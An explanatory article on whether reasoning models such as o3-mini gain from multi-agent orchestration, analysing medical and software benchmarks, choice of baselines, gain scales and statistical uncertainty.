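# Do reasoning models gain from working in multi-agent systems?

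## What is being compared when a reasoning model is put into a multi-agent system?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, both from January 2025, are early examples. A multi-agent system is a set of model instances, each with its own context (the text it can see), that pass messages to one another or whose outputs a program combines. Both use extra computation to get a better answer, but a reasoning model does so within one response, while a multi-agent system spreads the computation over many calls.

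Engineers can use reasoning models as the agents in a multi-agent system. It is unclear in advance whether this helps, because a reasoning model already does on its own much of what a team of agents does, such as checking a draft or trying another approach. Published answers differ partly because the studies compare different things.

### Chain of thought as a prompt and as a trained behaviour

Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. The usual practice in 2022 was to show a model a few sample questions with their answers and then ask a new one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each sample answer. For a question about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, the sample answer included the steps that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such samples,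 PaLM 540B, a large Google model, set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, without any retraining. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps themselves mattered. They had the model print a row of dots in place of the steps, or give its reasoning only after the answer, and in both cases scores were about the same as without a chain of thought. The row of dots was only as long as the equation for the problem, so this control rules out only a small amount of extra computation as the explanation. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported large improvements from replacing the worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". A model such as GPT-4o can therefore reason in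 steps when a user asks for it, and it is called a "non-reasoning model" because it lacks the training that reasoning models receive.

That training became public with OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one fails. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a process in more detail. The team gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct final answers in a required format, without supplying examples of human reasoning. During training, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Its responses also grew longer and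 began to include checks and alternative solutions that the team had not explicitly taught.

*Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition that also includes models trained on written-out reasoning or on another model's outputs. It calls these models' reasoning internalized and contrasts it with the externalized reasoning of agent frameworks.

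OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, as a small, cheap reasoning model for science, mathematics and programming. Developers could choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks. On competition mathematics, o3-mini roughly equalled its predecessor o1-mini at low effort and the larger o1 at medium effort. At high effort it beat both, scoring 83.6% on the AIME. A study that reports a score for "o3-mini" without the effort setting therefore does not fully specify its baseline.

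The model is now obsolete. OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page in April 2026 that API access would end on October 23, 2026. By November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 models as replacements for the larger o3 and had set January 14, 2027 as the end date for GPT-4o, which these studies often use as the non-reasoning comparison. These retirements will make the 2025 experiments hard for outside researchers to repeat.

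### The main forms of orchestration

Orchestration is the method for choosing which model calls to make, what input to give each call and how to combine the results. Six forms come up often.

The simplest method is majority voting over repeated samples, also known as self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, asked a model the same question 40 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and took the most frequent final answer. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on correct lines of reasoning agreeing on their answer more often than wrong ones do, and it needs questions with a fixed answer that a program can count. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that output made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities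 to its right and wrong solutions.

In self-refinement, one model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran up to four of these cycles with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Self-Refine*. Gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models had difficulty finding their errors in mathematics. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good. Gains in mathematics rose above 5 points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

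In debate, several instances of a model answer the same question, then revise their answers over a number of rounds after reading each other's. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reports that, across six tasks, debate beat both a single model using chain of thought and a single model reflecting on its own answer. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over a single model's sampled answers, is a stronger baseline than either. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) cite later work in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency.

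Role-playing panels give the instances different roles. In medical frameworks such as MedAgents and MDAgents, the agents act as specialists who discuss a case and check one another's conclusions. The best-known result for o3-mini comes from this kind of panel. Shao and colleagues found that the model scored 27.8% on hard medical questions when working alone and 35.1% inside MDAgents.

With a planner and workers, one model call splits the task into parts, further calls carry them out, and a last step joins the results. The plan is fixed before the work starts. An orchestrator with subagents is more flexible, because the orchestrator delegates a part, reads what comes back, and decides whether more work is necessary before assembling the final product. Kim and colleagues call this a centralized system and estimate how many model calls it makes. A single agent that takes *k* steps makes about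 *k* calls, while an orchestrator that runs *r* rounds with *n* subagents leads to on the order of *r* × *n* × *k*. Three rounds with three subagents therefore take roughly ninety calls where a single agent would make ten. Information is also lost, because each subagent has to compress its findings into a message.

### Three different baselines

Researchers can compare a multi-agent system with three different baselines. In a single pass, the model gets one call and no tools. In a single-agent system, one model works in one continuous context, where it may take many steps and use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The phrase "the model alone" can mean either of these. The third baseline is a simpler multi-agent system. Comparing debate with a majority vote, for example, tests whether exchanging messages adds anything to repeated attempts. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*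 (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between standalone models, single-agent systems and multi-agent systems. It treats this distinction as independent of whether the reasoning comes from training or from extra computation at the time of use, so a reasoning model can be used in any of the three.

Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent if one model instance controls one sequential loop, even if it uses tools and reflects on its own output. By that standard, self-refinement is a single-agent method. Voting is harder to classify. It is a minimal multi-agent system under the definition given at the start, because the samples have separate contexts and a program combines their outputs. But Wang and colleagues describe it as a "self-ensemble" on top of one model, and Shao and colleagues list it among prompting techniques. Kim and colleagues test a system with independent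 agents, but it concatenates the agents' outputs instead of taking a vote, so its poor results should not count against self-consistency.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a multi-agent system appears to outperform a single model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source harness (the software around a model, including its prompts, tools and control loop). The same model at the same effort scored 61% with an internal harness that had tools and was designed to maximize performance. If a team of o3-mini agents scored 55%, it would be 16 points ahead of the single model with Agentless but 6 points behind the single model with the internal harness.

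When a multi-agent system outperforms a single pass by one model, the gain mixes the effect of using several agents with that of extra steps, tools or attempts. Comparing the system with a single agent partly separates these effects, provided that agent is allowed as much reasoning as the whole team.

### Two questions and a choice of scale

The topic contains two questions that are easy to run together. One is whether orchestrated o3-mini beats o3-mini alone. To answer it a researcher needs two scores, and the difference between them is the orchestration gain. The other is whether a reasoning model's orchestration gain is larger than a non-reasoning model's. This takes four scores. With R for the reasoning model and N for the non-reasoning one, the quantity of interest is

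(R_orch − R_base) − (N_orch − N_base)

where "orch" marks the score inside the orchestrated system and "base" the score in the baseline. A positive result means that the reasoning model gains more, a negative one that it gains less. o3-mini may well improve in a team while GPT-4o improves by more, in which case orchestration helps reasoning models and helps them less than others. The highest final score settles nothing here, because a reasoning model that starts 20 points ahead can gain less and still finish first. Nor does it help to set an orchestrated GPT-4o against a bare o3-mini. That comparison concerns whether orchestration can replace the training, which matters to someone choosing what to buy but leaves both gains unmeasured.

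The four scores have to come from the same questions, the same form of orchestration and the same type of baseline. Ideally, R and N would also differ only in reasoning training. R1-Zero and its base model come close to this, but o3-mini and GPT-4o are separate products that also differ in general knowledge and much else. A difference in their gains may come from any of these differences.

Even with four clean scores, which model gains more can depend on how the gain is measured. In an invented example, orchestration lifts the reasoning model from 80 to 90 correct answers out of 100, and the non-reasoning model from 40 to 50. Both gain 10 correct answers, but the reasoning model's errors fall by half and the non-reasoning model's by only a sixth.

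| Invented example | Alone | Orchestrated | Gain in percentage points | Share of errors removed | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 80% | 90% | 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Non-reasoning model | 40% | 50% | 10 | 17% | 25% |

Three arithmetically correct measures of the gain give different results. In percentage points, the two models gain the same amount, and the formula gives zero. The reasoning model gains three times as much in share of errors removed (the gain divided by the starting score's distance from 100%). The non-reasoning model gains twice as much in relative improvement (the gain divided by the starting score).

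Published work uses all of these scales. Shao and colleagues report gains in percentage points. Kim and colleagues report a relative improvement of 80.8% for a centralized system on financial analysis, where the mean score rose from 0.349 to 0.631. This is a gain of 28.2 percentage points, which removes 43% of the errors. Comparing the 80.8% with a 7-point gain from another study would greatly overstate the difference between the two results.

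The same problem appears in published results. OpenAI's announcement of o1 lists scores for one sample and for a majority vote over 64 samples. On the AIME, voting raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4% and o1's from 74.4% to 83.3%. The reasoning model gained more points (8.9 against 4.1) and removed a far larger share of its errors (35% against 5%), but GPT-4o had the larger relative improvement (44% against 12%). When the starting score is this low, a small difference in it can greatly change the relative improvement. Elsewhere in the same announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's single-sample score as 12%, which would reduce its relative improvement to about 12%, level with o1's. The exam is also short, and on a paper of 15 problems, o1's gain is equivalent to going from 11.1 correct answers to 12.5.

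On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the same kind of vote raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points and o1's by only 0.7. The formula therefore yields −4.8 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with +4.8 on the AIME. GPT-4o gains more on GPQA Diamond by all three measures, so the choice of scale does not explain the change of sign. A plausible reason is that voting makes a model reliably right only on questions where the right answer is already its most common one. Voting adds nothing when the model is nearly always right or when one wrong answer dominates, so the gain depends on how many of a test's questions fall between these two cases for a given model. o1-preview, an earlier and weaker version of o1, started at 44.6% on the AIME and gained 12.1 points, more than either GPT-4o or o1.

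Percentage points are the most practical default, because they do not become huge when the starting score is near zero, and a reader can convert them to other measures if the starting scores are also reported. They understate the improvement of a model that starts near the top of the scale, since one that starts at 90% cannot gain more than 10 points, however good the orchestration. When R and N have very different starting scores, a claim that one gains more than the other is much safer if it also holds for the share of errors removed.

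## Does o3-mini do better in a team of agents than on its own?

In the most direct test, o3-mini scored about 7 percentage points higher in a team of agents than when it worked alone with only the question, and about 2 points higher than when it worked alone with a prompt to reason step by step. The 2-point gain could be due to chance. The 7-point gain is well outside sampling error, but the way the researchers chose the questions probably inflated it.

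The test is MedicalAgentsBench, the set of hard medical questions from Shao and colleagues. Two other experiments help interpret its result. OpenAI ran o3-mini on software problems with different harnesses, and Microsoft built a diagnostic panel that runs on o3, a larger model from the same family.

### How the medical test worked

MedicalAgentsBench has 862 multiple-choice questions with three to ten options each. The researchers put eight existing collections of medical questions to ten models, four of them reasoning models, and selected from the hard questions, meaning those that fewer than half of the models answered correctly. Seven subsets have 100 questions each, and two smaller ones have 89 from the study platform MedBullets and 73 from MMLU, a general academic test. On MedQA, a collection from medical licensing exams, o3-mini answered 93.0% of all questions correctly but only 52.9%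 of the hard ones.

The researchers compared nine methods, including chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and self-refinement. Multi-Persona has one model answer as several characters, such as a medical student, a professor and a researcher. MedPrompt runs several rounds of prompting and combines the answers. In MedAgents, specialist agents write a joint report and correct it. SPO uses trial runs to improve the prompt, while AFlow uses them to improve the whole sequence of model calls.

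The ninth method, MDAgents, gave o3-mini its highest score. Kim, Park and colleagues designed it in 2024 to fit the size of the team to the difficulty of the question. It works in four steps:

1. A moderator agent reads the question and rates its complexity as low, moderate or high.
2. The moderator recruits the staff. A simple question goes to one agent in the role of a general clinician, a moderate one to a panel of specialists, and a complex one to several teams.
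3. The staff work on the case. Panel members discuss it over several rounds until they agree, while teams work in sequence and hand reports to one another.
4. A final agent reads the results and chooses the answer.

An MDAgents score can include questions that only one agent worked on. To make the methods comparable, MedicalAgentsBench limited multi-round methods to two rounds and gave multi-agent methods three roles.

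### Most of the gain came from a prompt

The table shows the average accuracy over the nine subsets, with the difference from the chain-of-thought prompt in brackets. "Zero-shot" means the model received the question without worked examples or an instruction to reason.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.9 (−8.8) | 17.9 (−8.3) | 25.3 (−2.9) | 28.0 (−5.0) |
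| Chain-of-thought prompt | 19.7 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| Self-consistency | 19.4 (−0.3) | 25.9 (−0.3) | 26.3 (−1.9) | 32.3 (−0.7) |
| Multi-Persona | 20.0 (+0.3) | 27.9 (+1.7) | 29.4 (+1.2) | 34.5 (+1.5) |
| Self-refinement | 20.8 (+1.1) | 27.3 (+1.1) | 29.2 (+1.0) | 32.7 (−0.3) |
| MedPrompt | 18.1 (−1.6) | 24.3 (−1.9) | 26.7 (−1.5) | 33.6 (+0.6) |
| MedAgents | 18.3 (−1.4) | 25.9 (−0.3) | 26.8 (−1.4) | 32.4 (−0.6) |
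| MDAgents | 17.2 (−2.5) | 24.2 (−2.0) | 26.0 (−2.2) | 35.2 (+2.2) |
| SPO | 20.1 (+0.4) | 27.7 (+1.5) | not run | not run |
| AFlow | 20.1 (+0.4) | 29.8 (+3.6) | not run | not run |

The figures for o3-mini are slightly lower in the study's text, at 32.7% with the chain-of-thought prompt and, as mentioned earlier, 27.8% for zero-shot and 35.1% for MDAgents. In both sets of figures, MDAgents scores a little over 7 points higher than zero-shot, and the chain-of-thought prompt alone scores about 5 points higher. A single call to one model therefore achieved about two thirds of the team's apparent benefit.

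This prompt helped o3-mini a surprising amount, since the model already reasons before it answers. Much of the improvement comes from one subset, the hard questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options. The prompt raised o3-mini's score on that subset from 15.0% to 40.3%, but raised its scores on the other eight by an average of only 2.5 points. Without MMLU-Pro, MDAgents beats the zero-shot score by 4.8 points, and the prompt accounts for about half of that.

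An earlier version of the study, *MEDAGENTSBENCH* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), suggests a technical cause. It ran the agent methods only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 35% with a chain-of-thought prompt but 8% with either MedAgents or MDAgents, which is worse than random guessing among ten options. In the revised version, the same two frameworks score 37.7% and 39.7% on MMLU-Pro. A fault in how the software presented the options or read the answers would explain this jump better than a change in the quality of the discussion. The low zero-shot scores on MMLU-Pro hardly changed between versions, so they may still reflect a similar fault.

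The revision also changed the result for MDAgents. With GPT-4o, its average was 8.2 points below that of the chain-of-thought prompt in the first version and 2.0 points below in the revised version. Implementation details therefore changed the result by about 6 points, nearly three times the 2.2 points that MDAgents adds to o3-mini.

Whether o3-mini gains more than GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, depends on the baseline. If each model uses its best method, GPT-4o-mini gains 9.9 points over its zero-shot score and o3-mini gains 7.2. Over the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o-mini gains 1.1 points and o3-mini gains 2.2. The order also reverses when gains are measured as the share of errors removed, so the reversal isn't caused by measuring in points.

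The chain-of-thought baseline is the better one for judging a team, because the agents in these frameworks are also told to explain their reasoning. Comparing the team with a model given only the question would mix the effect of those instructions with the effect of working as a team. Even the chain-of-thought baseline doesn't use the same amount of computation as the team, since three agents over two rounds may write several times as much as one agent.

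The researchers never ran AFlow or SPO on o3-mini, so the comparison of best methods is incomplete. AFlow produced the table's largest gain over a chain-of-thought prompt, 3.6 points for GPT-4o. On that result, GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, gained more from orchestration than o3-mini did, but AFlow might have helped o3-mini as much or more.

### Are trained reasoning and agents complements?

Shao and colleagues conclude that trained reasoning and agent frameworks complement each other. The table supports this if it means only that the best system used both. o3-mini with MDAgents scored 35.2%, compared with 33.0% for o3-mini with a prompt and 29.8% for GPT-4o with its best framework.

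Economists use the word in a stronger sense, for two things that each make the other more valuable. That holds here only if the difference between the two models' orchestration gains is positive. The differences for MDAgents, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Reasoning model compared with non-reasoning model | Gains over zero-shot | Gains over the chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | +0.9 | +4.7 |
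| o3-mini and GPT-4o | +0.9 | +4.2 |
| o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | −5.6 | +0.3 |
| o1-mini and GPT-4o | −5.6 | −0.2 |

Only o3-mini fits the strong claim. o1-mini is also a reasoning model, but MDAgents lowered its score about as much as it lowered the GPT-4o models' scores. If reasoning training made a model suited to this kind of team, o1-mini should show at least part of the effect seen in o3-mini.

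Results from the other frameworks do little to change this conclusion. Six methods besides the plain chain-of-thought prompt were run on all four models. Compared with that prompt, they changed scores by an average of +0.5 points for o3-mini, −0.3 for GPT-4o, −0.7 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.8 for o1-mini. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o1-mini, therefore had the highest and lowest average changes. MedAgents, which also relies on a discussion among medical specialists, lowered o3-mini's score by 0.6 points.

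MDAgents was the best method in the table for o3-mini but, excluding zero-shot scores, the worst for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1-mini. Perhaps a framework with this many steps needs a level of skill that o3-mini had and o1-mini did not. Or its o3-mini score may be partly due to luck or to how the researchers ran it. Three runs on one sufficiently strong model are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

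Shao and colleagues also describe individual cases, which show why a team can have such a small average effect. In one, a five-year-old girl has a bone infection after a cat bite. The right drug is ampicillin–sulbactam, because it works against a bacterium that cats often carry. A single chain of thought chose vancomycin, a drug for a different infection. Self-refinement reached the right answer after reconsidering which bacterium was likely. In Multi-Persona, one of three characters had the right answer in the first round, but the other two favoured vancomycin, and by the second round all three favoured it.

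In a case of septic shock, by contrast, disagreement between the characters led the system to compare the reasons for two treatments and correct an error made in a single chain of thought. Extra reasoning within one model can also introduce errors, as when DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct answer to a question about a bowel obstruction, then abandoned it for a less likely diagnosis. The researchers infer from these cases that stronger reasoning reduces the value of added agents, except where the agents correct a specific kind of error. This inference fits poorly with complementarity in the strong sense and needs testing on a wider set of models.

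Using agents also raised the cost of each answer in this study, whereas switching from a non-reasoning to a reasoning model lowered it and improved accuracy. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for other clinical agents, which brought modest benefits but used more than ten times as many tokens and more than doubled the waiting time.

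### How far the hard questions inflate the gain

Testing on questions chosen because models got them wrong can make any later method look good, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It gets 50 right on its first attempt, and a researcher keeps the other 50 as a "hard set", on which the model's score is 0%. If the same model tries those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, and its score will rise to about 50% even though nothing about the model has changed.

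The effect in MedicalAgentsBench must be much weaker, because each of the filter's ten models had only one vote, but it works in the same direction. A question that o3-mini missed through bad luck was more likely to survive the filter than one it happened to get right, so the zero-shot score on the surviving questions is probably too low. This would exaggerate all the gains over zero-shot, including the one from the prompt.

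New zero-shot runs would remove most of the problem. The revised study reports zero-shot averages over three runs, but each of o3-mini's nine averages is within 0.3 points of the corresponding single score in the first version. This would be surprising if the runs were new and independent, because the stated variation between runs is as high as 2.1 points. The reported baseline may therefore still contain the bad luck that the filter selected for.

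The hard set also leans towards questions on which reasoning models do comparatively well, because six of the ten models used to filter it were non-reasoning ones. A question that only the four reasoning models answered correctly would stay in the set, since 40% got it right. A question that only the other six answered correctly would be dropped, since 60% did. This raises o3-mini's score, while the GPT-4o models start with low scores and so have more room to recover on a later attempt. That is probably part of the reason GPT-4o-mini gained 8.8 points from the prompt.

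Gains are also harder to interpret on subsets where models score below random guessing. PubMedQA questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. On the hard PubMedQA questions, o3-mini scored 15.0% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 20.4% with MDAgents. When a model is wrong this consistently, anything that makes its answers more random will raise its score. MDAgents improved the PubMedQA score of all four models, including the three whose overall average it lowered. This subset accounts for 5.4 of the 19.4 points that o3-mini gained over the chain-of-thought prompt, summed across nine subsets.

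Shao and colleagues checked the quality of the hard set in several ways. They filtered questions using models from several families, so that the set would not just reflect the weaknesses of one family. Medical students removed questions with wrong answer keys or missing images and rated how many reasoning steps the questions required. Their agreement was fairly good overall, with a kappa of 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was only 0.11 on MedBullets. The researchers also found fewer signs that models had memorized the questions in the hard set than in the full collections.

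These checks support the view that the questions are difficult for good reasons, but they do not measure how much a zero-shot score would rise on a second attempt. The comparison between MDAgents and the chain-of-thought prompt is more reliable, because the filter used zero-shot answers, which neither method supplied. Some doubt remains even there, because Tang and colleagues wrote in the first version that they gave priority to questions that need several steps of reasoning, "as evidenced by the performance gap between base models and agent-based approaches". If they used that gap to pick individual questions, the selection favoured agents directly.

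### Is a 2-point gain more than chance?

For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 862 questions and a score of about one third, it is 1.6 points. The error in a difference between two systems is usually smaller than this would suggest, because both answered the same questions and neither benefits from an easier set. If *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the systems gets right, and δ is the difference in their scores, the standard error of the difference is

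√((*d* − δ²)/*n*)

*d* can't be calculated from the published averages. If it is 10%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and if it is 20%, about 1.5 points. The 95% margin is roughly twice the standard error, or between 2.1 and 3.0 points. The 2.2-point gain over the prompt is about equal to that margin or smaller than it. The 7.2-point gain over zero-shot is well above the margin, though the margin covers only sampling error and not the effects of the filter.

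The difference in averages is also not quite statistically significant when compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation was 0.9 points across the three chain-of-thought runs and 1.1 points across the three MDAgents runs, so the averages are about 2.7 standard errors apart. The usual threshold for so few runs is slightly higher.

MDAgents beat the prompt on eight of the nine subsets, which would be fairly unlikely if the two were equally good. But MDAgents was also the best of six alternatives to the prompt, and a method picked for having the highest score usually looks better than it is. A fair test would rerun MDAgents and the prompt on new questions.

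An oddity in the published scores adds to the doubt. Three complete runs on 100 questions produce 300 answers, so an average score has to end in .0, .3 or .7. All seven of o3-mini's chain-of-thought scores on the 100-question subsets fit this pattern, but five of its seven MDAgents scores do not (58.5, 20.4, 29.9, 29.6 and 23.5). One possible explanation is that some runs gave no usable answer to some questions and the researchers left these out of the average. If 3% of answers were missing, counting them as wrong would lower the MDAgents score from 35.2% to 34.1% and halve the gain.

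### The same model with different harnesses

On software problems, o3-mini can gain far more from its harness than it did from the medical team. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two setups, in which the model solved 39% and 61% of the 477 SWE-bench Verified problems OpenAI used. The 22-point difference is about 105 problems.

The lower score comes from Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed procedure and allows it up to five tries to produce a candidate repair. The higher one comes from an internal harness in which the model can edit files, run the program and debug it repeatedly. In both cases OpenAI averaged the success rate over the attempts rather than counting only the best one, though under Agentless it left out attempts that produced no valid repair unless no attempt produced one.

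The run with tools used a slightly earlier version of o3-mini, so the two results are not perfectly comparable. OpenAI describes the changes between the versions as small, and they are unlikely to explain much of the earlier version's 22-point lead. Which model scores higher also depends on the harness. OpenAI's larger o1 scored 48% with Agentless, 9 points above o3-mini with the same harness but 13 points below o3-mini with tools.

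A later OpenAI chart comparing o3-mini with the company's open-weight gpt-oss models shows o3-mini scoring 49.3% on the same benchmark. Researchers studying o3-mini teams on this benchmark could therefore choose from three published baselines.

Tools do not help in every setting. OpenAI also asked o3-mini to reproduce code changes that its own employees had made, using Python and command-line tools, and the model scored 0%. It kept trying to call a tool that did not exist, even after repeated corrections, and OpenAI suspects that the resulting long conversations made its performance worse. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A team of agents that all made the same mistake in calling tools would presumably fail as well, and fixing the software that connects the agents to their tools could then be mistaken for a large gain from teamwork.

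### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

In MedicalAgentsBench, the model receives all the information at the start, whereas a doctor usually has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested models on these decisions in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They did not test o3-mini, but they did test the related models o3 and o4-mini.

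Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The system under test can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a suitable request. When a request goes beyond the published case, the gatekeeper invents a result consistent with the rest of the file, so that the system can't infer from a missing result that the test was irrelevant. A separate copy of o3 grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers also add up the price of the medical tests.

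The orchestrator, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after every finding. The second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After a structured discussion, the panel agrees on the next question, test or diagnosis.

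Nori and colleagues ran o3 with a minimal prompt and in several versions of the panel. In the ensemble in the last row, several panels work on the case independently, and then another panel selects the final diagnosis.

| Setup with o3 | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of medical care per case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
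| Ensemble of panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than o3 with the minimal prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ensemble solved about 21 more, which was significant. Both also reduced medical costs by a statistically significant amount, so a team can be worthwhile for a reasoning model even when it hardly changes how often the model is right.

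The panel saved money, for example, in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitizer. With the minimal prompt, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. It reached the right diagnosis for $795.

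The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across all the models, which included GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama models. The gains were largest for models with low starting scores and were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models. Nori and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of OpenAI's reasoning models to their high starting scores. MDAgents showed the opposite pattern, with o3-mini gaining accuracy over a chain-of-thought prompt and the GPT-4o models losing accuracy.

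The gains do not seem to come from fitting the panel to the cases used to develop it. The developers built it mainly with GPT-4.1 and kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until the design was final. The panel with o3 diagnosed 83.9% of those cases correctly, about the same as on the full set.

It is less clear that the gains come from having several agents. The minimal prompt includes instructions to order tests and ask enough questions, but nothing about cost, a ranked list of diagnoses or evidence against the leading one. The panel's instructions cover all of these. In the transcript that Nori and colleagues published, the doctors' contributions appear as short notes within a single message, so the ordinary panel may be closer to one agent with a detailed checklist than to a team with separate contexts. To separate the effect of the checklist from that of having several agents, researchers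 would have to give a single o3 agent the same checklist without the roles.

The ensemble is fully a multi-agent system because its panels work independently. It scored 3.6 points higher than the ordinary panel, a difference of about 11 cases. But it also had several attempts at each case, and Nori and colleagues did not report what o3 would score with the minimal prompt if it made as many attempts and chose among its own diagnoses.

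## Do stronger reasoners gain less from extra agents?

In most published comparisons, stronger reasoners gain less from extra agents. A model that already handles a task well alone tends to gain less from a team on that task. o3-mini's result with MDAgents therefore looks unusual, because the reasoning model improved while the GPT-4o models got worse. The cause of the general pattern is less certain, because a stronger model usually also has more knowledge and better tool use, and only a few experiments change the reasoning alone.

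### From ChatGPT to Gemini 2.0 Flash

Early developers of multi-agent frameworks reported large gains over ChatGPT working alone. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer and stronger model. The three frameworks were MetaGPT, in which agents play the roles in a software company; self-collaboration, which divides programming between an analyst, a coder and a tester; and debate.

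| Framework and benchmark | ChatGPT, alone and in a team | Gain in points | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone and in a team | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval (programming) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 20.7 | 90.2%, 93.2% | 3.0 |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP (programming) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 16.0 | 79.6%, 80.8% | 1.2 |
| Debate on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77%, 85% | 8 | 93.8%, 94.6% | 0.8 |

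The paper reports the first gain as 10.7 points, but its scores give 20.7. The share of errors removed also shrinks, from 63% to 31% on HumanEval, from 33% to 6% on MBPP and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K. Having less room for improvement therefore cannot fully explain the smaller gains.

However, the ChatGPT scores in the table are those the frameworks' developers published, while Gao and colleagues produced the Gemini scores themselves. They could not reproduce the gain reported for self-collaboration, so they rewrote its prompts and dropped the tester. Part of the fall on MBPP may be because the original gain was smaller than reported. Some of the Gemini gains are also too small to trust. In a second table in the same paper, debate lowers the GSM8K score from 94.0% to 93.6%. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini 2.0 Flash is a reasoning model, so the comparison concerns general progress in models.

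Gao and colleagues also compared the team of agents with the single agent question by question. On about 80% of questions, both were right or both were wrong. When the researchers replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share that both got right grew, while the shares that only one got right stayed about the same. This fits poorly with their conclusion, because the gain in percentage points equals the share of questions that only the team gets right minus the share that only the single agent gets right. If neither share changes much, the gain does not shrink much.

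One of their examples shows how a team can wrongly answer a question that one agent would have solved. In a mathematics debate, a solver found the correct answer, 55. The summarizing agent told the solvers only that they disagreed, and in the next round the same solver changed its answer to 28. A single agent would still have had the earlier solution in its context.

The clearest gain with Gemini 2.0 Flash came on the AIME, where debate raised the score from 25.0% to 38.3%. The team wrote 11 times as many tokens as the single agent, so the gain may come from extra computation. Tests that give both the same number of tokens can check this. A low starting score did not guarantee a large gain. On the hard version of BigCodeBench, another programming test, the single agent scored 22.3% and the team 23.0%.

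### One protocol for nine models and six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tried to remove such differences in procedure. They gave every system the same task prompts and tools, and aimed to give each the same total budget. They tested a single agent, independent agents, a centralized team with three subagents, a decentralized team whose three agents debate for three rounds, and a hybrid team with an orchestrator and subagents that can also message each other.

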